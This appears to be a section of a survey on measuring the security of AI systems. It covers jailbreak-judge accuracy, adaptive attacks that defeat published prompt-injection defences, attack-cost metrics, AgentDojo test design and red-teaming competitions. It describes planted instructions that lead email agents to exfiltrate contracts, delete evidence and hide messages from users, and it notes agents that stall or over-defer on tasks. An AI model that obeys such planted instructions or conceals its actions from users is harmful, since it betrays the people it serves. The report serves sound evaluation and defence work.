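Disagreement does not show which judge is right, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories. Garak's judges matched its labels 72 percent of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89 percent of the time. This gain comes from replacing garak's judges with Grok-4.1, although the paper presents it as a gain from verification. GPT-5.2 only measured it. Replacing all the judges added $5.25 to a scan that cost roughly $15, while replacing just the few worst added 15 cents and raised agreement to 82 percent. Garak's judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including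 one that tests whether a model repeats leaked text (88 percent against 79).

Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. This figure is the share of responses in a category on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, drawn as a band around the measured rate, and nobody observed a score change that much. The rate would move by the full amount only if every disagreement went in the same direction, since disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out. The band can also be wider than 33 points, because the two models agreed on only 59.5 percent of responses in the category Topic, which would give a band of about 40 points either way.

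The reference labels are the weak point because they came from a language model, GPT-5.2, which may make the same mistakes as Grok-4.1. As a check, the first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 percent of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had labelled the attack a success and the author labelled it a failure.

If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7 percent of responses, each judge's true accuracy can differ from the reported figure by at most 7 points. In the worst case, Grok-4.1 falls to 82 percent and garak's judges rise to 79, which cuts Grok-4.1's lead from 17 points to 3. The check of GPT-5.2 was small, so its error rate could be as high as 11 percent. At that rate, Grok-4.1 could lose its lead, but only if it shared nearly all of GPT-5.2's errors, which is unlikely. The finding that the choice of judge changes the score does not depend on GPT-5.2.

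### Language-model judges under pressure

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automatic judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One judge was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. The other three were small, freely available language models. Gao then added harmless wording around answers that a judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content unchanged, and counted how often the verdict flipped. The false-positive rates and attack success rates below follow from Gao's figures.

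| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the same answers | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | – | – | 45% | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 100% |

A developer could therefore report either 3 or 53 percent for the same answers. Someone with access to the classifier's parameters could also flip 21 of 30 confident verdicts. The added wording misled a human annotator in two of 80 cases. Gao did not tune the instructions given to the language models, and much larger models are now available, so the low true-positive rates are weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform.

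*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate judges are on unfamiliar attacks, models and topics. The study used 100 HarmBench requests with five kinds of attack on four models, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges often did little better than chance. When the attack was just the plain request, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Having the judges vote did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

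The same classifier was right 90 percent of the time in Gao's test and 88 percent in one of Mu's. Much of the gap between these figures and the "coin flip" probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the answers. To save labour, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and only 22 percent of those actually were. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the "coin flip" describes accuracy on hard cases, not over a whole test.

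Hard cases still matter because some attacks produce many of them. One of the five attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes. This removes false positives but ignores successes the judge missed, so the corrected rate tends to be too low.

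Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the automatic grader caught only 69 percent of the answers that an annotator counted as successes, in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

Mu's comparison of six judges on 730 human-labelled answers is more encouraging. The best judge, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right on 92 percent of one dataset and 95 percent of another, with false-positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. A judge that used the same underlying model to give a single verdict was right on 85.5 percent of the second dataset, but 35 percent of the successes it reported were false. The JADES team also built the first dataset, though not the second. Even a false-positive rate of 3.9 percent is too high for measuring a system on which attacks succeed 1 percent of the time.

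### What a calibrated judge needs

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors on the kind of answers it will score. It starts with written success criteria that settle borderline cases. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) required an answer specific enough for an expert to assess, so a judge that is right by one standard may be wrong by the other.

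People then have to label a sample for each system and each type of attack, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include answers the judge did not flag, since otherwise nobody can tell how many successes it missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two systems can reverse their ranking. On biology exam questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. After a correction with shared error rates, the better model appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading the better model's answers. These were exam answers, not attacks, but the correction formula is the same.

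A change of language also requires new labels. Both of Mu's datasets are in English. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) provides a Chinese-language test for judges, with 8,877 requests altered by 21 attack methods.

Finally, the tester has to publish the true-positive and false-positive rates, with sample sizes and confidence intervals. The *AI Security Leaderboard* comes close. Its team labelled 600 attempts by hand, had two people label a fifth of them independently, and reported that the automatic judge agreed with the human labels 89 percent of the time. But that is a single figure pooled over two datasets, and the 46 and 60 percent example shows that overall accuracy is not enough to compare systems. Garak now publishes error measures for 38 of its judges in *Detector Quality Metrics*, although some of the reference labels come from language models.

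Full calibration requires many human labels. Comparing five systems under four types of attack takes 4,000 labels at 200 for each combination of system and attack type, and a new version of a system may need a fresh sample.

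## How strong must the attacker in a test be?

Even a perfect judge can only score the attacks that somebody tried. If all 200 hostile messages from a public collection fail against the email assistant, a thief can still write a new one that might work.

Fixed lists of known attacks make systems look more secure than they are, partly because developers can read the lists too. FAR.AI, the non-profit behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, rewrote published jailbreaks before using them because it expected providers to have blocked the original wording. Fixed lists also contain no attacks designed for the particular defence under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) planted instructions for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in the test environment AgentDojo. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked, but a program that revised its attacks after each response succeeded in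 75 percent of cases.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | What it means if nothing works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Sends the same prepared attacks to every system | These attacks fail |
| Automated search | Uses software to generate many new attacks and keep the promising ones | This search found nothing within its budget |
| Adaptive attack | Designs or adjusts the attack for the defence under test | The ways round this defence that the tester thought of fail |
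| Skilled people | Invent attacks, and use any of the above | These people found nothing in the time they had |

The levels overlap, since an expert may write search software for one particular defence. A more elaborate attack is also not stronger against every system. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks that continue over a conversation. Single-message attacks had similar success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19 percent) and GPT-5.4 (2.74 percent), but the rates over a conversation were 11.16 percent for Claude and 24.68 percent for GPT. Three Amazon Nova models resisted the conversations better than the single messages. A tester who runs only the elaborate attack can therefore miss a weakness to simpler ones.

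Two tests from the summer of 2026 show how the choice of attacker affects results for the same models. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as biology or hacking. It found none for Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, but it used only attacks written in advance, because searching against each live model would have cost too much at that scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested both fixed ways of disguising a request and searches that adapted to the models' answers, using 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed disguises almost never worked, but the adaptive searches succeeded on some requests. The two results are compatible, because an attack can work on a few requests without being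 universal.

### What happened with misleading images

Researchers first met this problem in image recognition. Those proposing a new defence would typically run an existing attack, report that the defence held, and publish. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences from one leading conference. Standard attacks use the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to each pixel will push the model furthest towards an error. Seven of the nine defences had obscured the gradient without removing the weakness, so the standard attacks failed. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen defences, although the developers had tried to test them with adapted attacks.

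AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, made part of this work routine. It runs four different attacks that have no settings to tune, so developers cannot weaken the test of their own defence by choosing bad settings. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to give many models scores that anyone can reproduce, under the same limit on how far each pixel may change, for example 8/255 of the brightness range.

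That number measures progress better than it measures security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test defences, lists both among the reasons for testing. Someone who alters a stop sign doesn't have to stay within a limit of 8/255. A model that fails under the limit is certainly weak, but a sticker may still fool one that passes. AutoAttack is also a fixed procedure, so testing a new defence may still require an attack designed for it.

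### Why language models have no AutoAttack

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that almost everything that made the problem manageable for images is missing for language models. Image tests limit how much an attacker can change the pixels because the right label depends on the image. If the attacker turns a cat into a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. A chatbot's provider wants no harmful answers to any input, so researchers let the attacker write anything. Without a limit, two testers cannot claim to have searched the same range of inputs. Some successful attacks are also trivial, such as typing a harmful sentence and asking the model to repeat it.

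Searching that space is hard as well. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so gradients are a poor guide. There is also no formula for "harmful" that software could maximise, so researchers often substitute a simpler goal, such as getting the model to begin its answer by agreeing. Algorithms that need little computation found more effective attacks on image models than any person could, but Rando and colleagues point out that the best attacks on language models often still come from people. Providers also update closed models without saying so, which prevents others from repeating a test.

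The argument applies most strongly to jailbreaks. In tests of agents, success can be clearly defined, for example as a file leaving the system, which removes one of the obstacles. But the attacker can still write anything, and no known algorithm reliably finds the most effective message. Rando and colleagues add that even the simple image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so a standard attack would make it possible to see progress but would not guarantee it.

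### Twelve defences tested again

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Some of these defences add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

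The results for planted instructions in AgentDojo show the gap between the two kinds of test. Each pair of columns gives the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed attack and the adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
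| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, all eight configurations have the same score against the fixed attack, while success rates under adaptive attack range from 47 to 81 percent. The underlying model also matters, since none of the GPT-5 Mini rates reaches 90 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise them, but they did not test this.

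Among the other defences, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96 percent with the study's own attacks. Attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of cases. With Data Sentinel in place, the attacker made the model do a different task with over 80 percent accuracy. The tests followed the original papers and used different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's actions before it reads any outside content, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. The study therefore does not show that every kind of defence fails.

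A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate at the expense of useful work. With the Protect AI filter on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without it. An assistant that refuses to read email will never follow malicious instructions in one, so a test of a defence has to report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed.

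### People against software

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked. The program succeeded in 69 percent of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

Those figures overstate people's advantage because they compare a crowd with a single run of the software. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the software beat the other two. The crowd may still be the better model for a company that faces many attackers, since only one of them needs to succeed.

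Success rates per submission are a poor guide to security when the attackers are people. In one challenge with the MELON defence, only 0.4 percent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked, yet the scenario counts as broken. In another, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3 percent without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent with it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. Participants differed widely in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the rates may differ because different people made the attempts.

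### What the attacker can see

A black-box attacker sees only outputs, while a white-box attacker has the whole model. Some attackers fall between the two because they see outputs and also scores, such as a filter's confidence that a message is hostile. Scores help an attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search program received the filters' scores, so it tested the filters more harshly than an outsider without scores would. Hiding the scores is still not enough protection, because participants in the competition defeated the filters without knowing which defences were in place.

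Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, the attack program succeeded in 76 percent of cases without that knowledge and 95 percent with it. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and attackers can buy products and study them.

Full access to a model does not automatically make a test stronger. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An attack that used the model's gradients succeeded on 54 percent of requests within ten steps, while one that needed only queries and ready-made templates succeeded on 90 percent. A gradient attack prepared on one open model and used on another worked 15 percent of the time. A tester who reports a "white-box" result may thus have used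 a weak attack despite having extensive access. The greater danger of open models is that anyone can alter them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and that an attacker can switch off any separate monitoring.

The outsider who wants the company's contracts sees almost nothing of its email assistant. But he knows which product the company uses, so he can buy a subscription and practise on his own copy. The test should therefore apply the limit of a few hundred messages to the company's mailbox but not to his preparation.

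### Measuring effort

If a determined attacker nearly always gets in eventually, the success rate stops distinguishing one system from another. Engineers in older branches of security ask instead how much work it takes to break a system, which they call its work factor. Testers of AI have begun to measure effort in several ways:

| Indicator | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to first success | Shows how many chances the defender has to notice | Leaves out practice on another copy |
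| Computation | Puts very different methods on one scale | Rises with the size of the target, however well it resists |
| Money | Allows comparison with what the attacker could gain | Depends on current prices and on who already has the tools |
| Expert hours | Captures inventiveness that software lacks | Depends on the expert, and few testers can afford repeats |
| Time to first success | Shows how quickly a defender must react | Shrinks when many attackers work at once |

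In the AgentDojo tests, the search program needed a median of 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, 58 for GPT-5 Mini, and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the program never succeeded, so they understate the effort, especially for the most resistant systems.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack's computation in arithmetic operations. Three attacks all reached a 100 percent success rate on the untuned version of Tulu 3, but the most demanding needed more than six times as much computation as the least demanding to succeed on half the requests. Comparing targets is harder because larger models need more computation per query. For the gradient attack, the computation rose twentyfold between the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models. The largest has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each query takes about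 14 times the computation, and much of the rise would have occurred even if both models resisted equally well.

FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. It split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The last column gives the estimated cost.

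| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's choices raised the yield from 6 to 77 percent for Grok and from 2 to 46 percent for Gemini, so the cost estimates are too high for an experienced attacker. An attacker who first had to build the tools would spend more than estimated. FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the $14,000 figure is "not a certificate of safety".

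The count may also have left out some jailbreaks, because the judge missed 23.6 percent of real successes in FAR.AI's labelled sample. At that rate, a jailbreak that actually works on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. FAR.AI argues that this does not affect the comparison between models. That is plausible, given counts of 63 and 18 against zero.

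In the best-known measurements of expert time, AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later, a roughly fortyfold increase. This is good evidence that the second system had stronger safeguards, but it only weakly supports a general trend, because it covers two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

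Much of the difference arose because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour attack required finding a new one. Once somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may need only minutes to repeat it.

### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose a tester tries to steal 50 documents from each of two email assistants. The tester makes up to 200 attempts per document, stopping once it leaks, and each attempt costs 50 cents. Both assistants leak 30 of the 50 documents, an attack success rate of 60 percent.

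| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents leaked | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Average attempts per leaked document | 4 | 40 |
| Cost per leaked document, without failures | $2 | $20 |
| Attempts on the 20 documents that never leaked | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per leaked document, with failures | $69 | $87 |

Where breaking B is possible, it costs ten times as much as breaking A. The last row barely shows this difference because it uses a formula from *TRACE* (2026) that divides the average spending per goal by the success rate. Most of the spending here goes on documents that never leak, and the amount depends on the tester's limit of 200 attempts. A real thief would probably give up sooner. If he stopped after ten attempts per document, he would still get most of what A can leak but probably much less from B.

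*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that gives a success less credit the more queries it took. This score would distinguish A from B, but a middling value could mean that the attacker achieved half the goals immediately or all of them slowly. A curve showing the share of goals achieved within each number of queries distinguishes these cases.

Whether a tenfold difference in cost matters depends on the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that raising the cost of an attack can protect a system, just as lowering its success rate can, because attackers want a return on their money. Nasr and colleagues reply, in effect, that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on rented computers. At $20 per mailbox, an attack may be too expensive for a spammer who wants thousands of them, but neither $2 nor $20 would deter a competitor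 who wants one contract.

### When can a tester stop?

A tester whose attacks keep failing eventually has to stop, but can still report an upper limit on the success rate of random attacks. If none of n independent random attempts works, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on Claude Fable 5, this means that at most about 0.3 percent of the combinations are universal jailbreaks. That could still be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations, and attackers do not choose at random.

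A test with a fixed limit on attempts cannot distinguish very hard goals from impossible ones, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports an automated method that eventually succeeded on every request it tried against 40 models. The median number of rounds was under ten for 31 of the models, but the hardest request took 926.

Running an attack until it stops producing new successes does not work either. The search program in the AgentDojo tests usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, yet people later succeeded in all the scenarios where it had failed. A lack of progress may only mean that one method has reached its limit.

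A more defensible rule is to base the test on the threat model. If the company expects an outsider to spend a week attacking its system, the test should include at least a week's work by someone of similar skill, and more if many outsiders are likely to try. The testers should also attack an unprotected version of the same system, because their failure to break the protected version is weak evidence of security if they cannot break the unprotected one either. They can then report, for example, that they broke the unprotected version in two hours but found no successful attack on the protected one in 300 hours and 50,000 queries. This result sets a minimum for the effort those testers would need, but it is much weaker evidence about what other people could do. Certifiers of ordinary security products also grade attackers by effort, but nobody has established how many hours without a success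 should be enough for an AI system.

Any such minimum also gets out of date. Nasr and colleagues' search program used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its attacks. With a stronger model, the same program may find in 100 queries what it missed in 800, and a few dollars of computing may do work that now takes an expert a day. Defenders cannot count on more capable target models to offset this, since AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

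Testers could measure how quickly test results become outdated by keeping an old version of a system and attacking it again every few months with the newest models. Any rise in the success rate would come from better attacks, because the target had not changed. For closed models, the provider would have to keep the old version available, including its filters.

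## How is the security of AI agents measured?

Testers of AI agents log every action and check what the actions changed, because an agent's written output may not reveal a leak. For example, an email assistant can send a contract to a stranger and then write a harmless summary.

### One test, step by step

AgentDojo is the best-known benchmark of this kind and the source of several results in the previous sections. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *AgentDojo* (2024) with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, and later versions have 949. Each case combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal in one of four simulated settings: an office with email and files, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack.

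For the email assistant, a case in this style would run as follows:

1. The tester loads a fixed mailbox and file store, and plants an instruction in one message. The text poses as the user and asks for a contract to go to an outside address.
2. The tester gives the assistant the user's task, which is to summarise today's mail.
3. The assistant calls one tool to list the inbox and another to read the messages. The planted instruction reaches the model along with the rest of the text.
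4. The model chooses its next tool call. It may write the summary, or it may first open the contract and send it. The test software carries out each call in the simulated mailbox and logs it.
5. When the assistant stops, one check establishes whether the user got a correct summary. A separate check searches the sent mail for the contract and the attacker's address.

Because the two checks are separate, a run can pass both, in which case the user may never notice the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also describes a control in AgentDojo, in which the tester openly gives the agent the attacker's goal as a user's task. If the agent can't complete that task, a failed attack with the same goal is not evidence that the agent resisted it.

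### Six indicators from one log

Suppose the company runs four tasks, each once with an attack and once without. Its rules allow the assistant to send mail outside the company or delete anything only if the user asks.

| Run | User's task | Attack | Tool calls | Calls that break the rules | Task done | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the mail | No | 2 | 0 | Yes | – |
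| 2 | Reply to Anna | No | 3 | 0 | Yes | – |
| 3 | Send an invoice to accounts | No | 3 | 1 | No | – |
| 4 | Book a room | No | 3 | 0 | Yes | – |
| 5 | Summarise the mail | Yes | 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Reply to Anna | Yes | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 7 | Send an invoice to accounts | Yes | 4 | 1 | No | No |
| 8 | Book a room | Yes | 1 | 0 | No | No |

In run 3 the assistant sent the invoice to a customer by mistake. In run 5 it wrote the summary, but it also sent the contract to the attacker and deleted the sent copy. In run 7 it sent the attacker the wrong file, and in run 8 it read the hostile message and stopped working.

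AgentDojo uses the first three indicators below. The other three come from *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents.

| Indicator | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task success without attack | Share of unattacked runs that complete the user's task | 3/4 = 75% |
| Task success under attack | Share of attacked runs that complete the user's task | 2/4 = 50% |
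| Targeted ASR | Share of attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal | 1/4 = 25% |
| Unsafe action rate | Share of all runs with at least one action that breaks the rules | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Policy adherence rate | Share of all actions that follow the rules | 20/24 = 83% |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action | 2 |

The unsafe action rate includes run 7, which is not counted in the targeted ASR because the attacker got the wrong file. It also includes run 3, where the unsafe action was an accident. To measure security, a tester should therefore calculate the rate separately for attacked runs (50 percent) and unattacked runs (25 percent).

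The policy adherence rate looks better than the others because harmless actions dilute the harmful ones. If the assistant had listed the inbox a hundred more times, the rate would have risen to 97 percent, although the assistant would still have leaked the same contract. Dehghantanha notes that in a test under attack, the policy adherence rate and the unsafe action rate add up to about 100 percent only if each run consists of a single action.

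The tester measures the privilege-escalation distance on a map of the system, not from the log. The map has an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and the distance is the number of arrows on the shortest route from something an outsider controls to something only the user should be able to do. In the email assistant, one arrow leads from incoming mail to the model and another from the model to the sending tool, so the distance is 2. If the user had to approve all outgoing mail, the route to sending would have three arrows, but the distance would still be 2 because the model could delete messages without approval.

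Designers can use this indicator to find unguarded routes before testing. It does not estimate how often an attack will succeed, because an approval box that users click without reading adds as much distance as a strict check.

### An agent that does nothing

An assistant that never responds would have a targeted ASR and an unsafe action rate of zero. Its policy adherence rate would be undefined because there would be no actions to count. Only the two task success rates, both zero, would show that it completes no tasks.

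The attack success rate alone can rank two defences equal even when one leaves the agent far less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* tested GPT-4o on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks for agents, with added attacks that try to steal data. With a detector for planted instructions, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 7 percent of its tasks even without an attack, down from 52 percent. A filter that removed the suspicious text and passed on the rest also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 59 percent of its tasks.

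A model's caution can have the same effect without any added defence. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in AgentDojo under the default instructions, but in the logs, the model often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers then told the model that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would distort the result less.

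One remedy is to count the attacked runs in which the agent completes the task and breaks no rule. Only run 6 in the invented log qualifies, which gives 25 percent. The silent assistant would score zero. This figure should be reported with the separate rates, because it does not distinguish an agent that obeys attackers from one that gives up.

### How current models score

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives scores for 11 models whose parameters anyone can download. The company tested them with the tasks and standard attacks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn has longer tasks, such as shopping and work on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which some instructions from third parties are helpful. An agent therefore can't do well by ignoring every third-party instruction.

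Each attack success cell below gives two rates. The first is for the agent with its original instructions, and the second is with an added short paragraph instructing it to treat whatever its tools return as data. The last column gives task success with the original instructions and no attack, first for AgentDojo and then for AgentDyn.

| Model | ASR, AgentDojo tasks | ASR, AgentDyn tasks | Task success |
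|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 92%, 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 94%, 82% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% → 0.3% | 4.6% → 2.3% | 61%, 22% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | 17.0% → 0.5% | 90%, 63% |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% | 88%, 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% | 75%, 78% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% | 84%, 77% |

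In 2025, *Indirect Prompt Injections* measured an attack success rate of 58 percent for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Five of the 11 models Reflection AI tested now have rates below 1 percent. The two tests used different software to run the agents, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the best models have clearly learned to resist this attack. Reflection AI points out that Nemotron's low rates are weaker evidence because the model completes few tasks.

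The added paragraph also changes the ranking. Inkling does worse than GPT-OSS without it and better with it, so a buyer needs the score for the configuration that the company will use. The attack stayed the same after Reflection AI added the paragraph, so the lower rates do not measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

A second test of Beam shows the limits of the low scores. Gray Swan used an automated attacker called Shade on 85 coding and personal assistance scenarios, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection AI reports that single attempts rarely worked, but Shade could still find a working attack in most scenarios.

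### NIST's hijacking experiments

NIST had shown the same weakness of fixed attacks in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

The testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was written on. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded in 11 percent of cases, and the strongest new one in 81 percent. Choosing the best of several attacks slightly inflates the result, but it cannot explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The new attacks also worked in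 the bank, travel and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

CAISI then added more dangerous goals to AgentDojo, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending out all of a user's files. Attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The agent often ran the malicious program but less often stole large amounts of data. A company that cares most about its files would learn little from the average, and a single theft could do more damage than many harmless emails.

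The testers also tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent. Trying each attack only once had understated the risk, as it had with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents in a competition with a much larger group of attackers in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second competition, held in late 2025.

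| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Source of the attack | The user or planted content | Planted content only |

Participants in the first competition broke every model in every scenario. Zou and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 12.7 percent. This is higher than the 3.4 percent in the table because they divide by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. By their measure, planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7 percent. Part of that difference may come from which type of attack the skilled participants spent their time on.

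The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark. Models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios when each scenario was attacked once, and most came close to 100 percent when each was attacked ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition, were also vulnerable.

The second competition made success harder because in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. One judge, a program, checks whether the assistant marked the message as read, and the other, a language model, scores whether the final answer conceals what happened. Without the second judge, the results would not distinguish an attack the user would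 notice from one the user would discover only after missing the deadline.

Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5 percent, and those against Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5 percent. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The rates include attempts that participants never submitted for judging, so a few unnoticed successes may have been counted as failures.

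Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. That claim is too strong, because the rates include participants' many failed attempts, and an attacker who finds one working message can reuse it.

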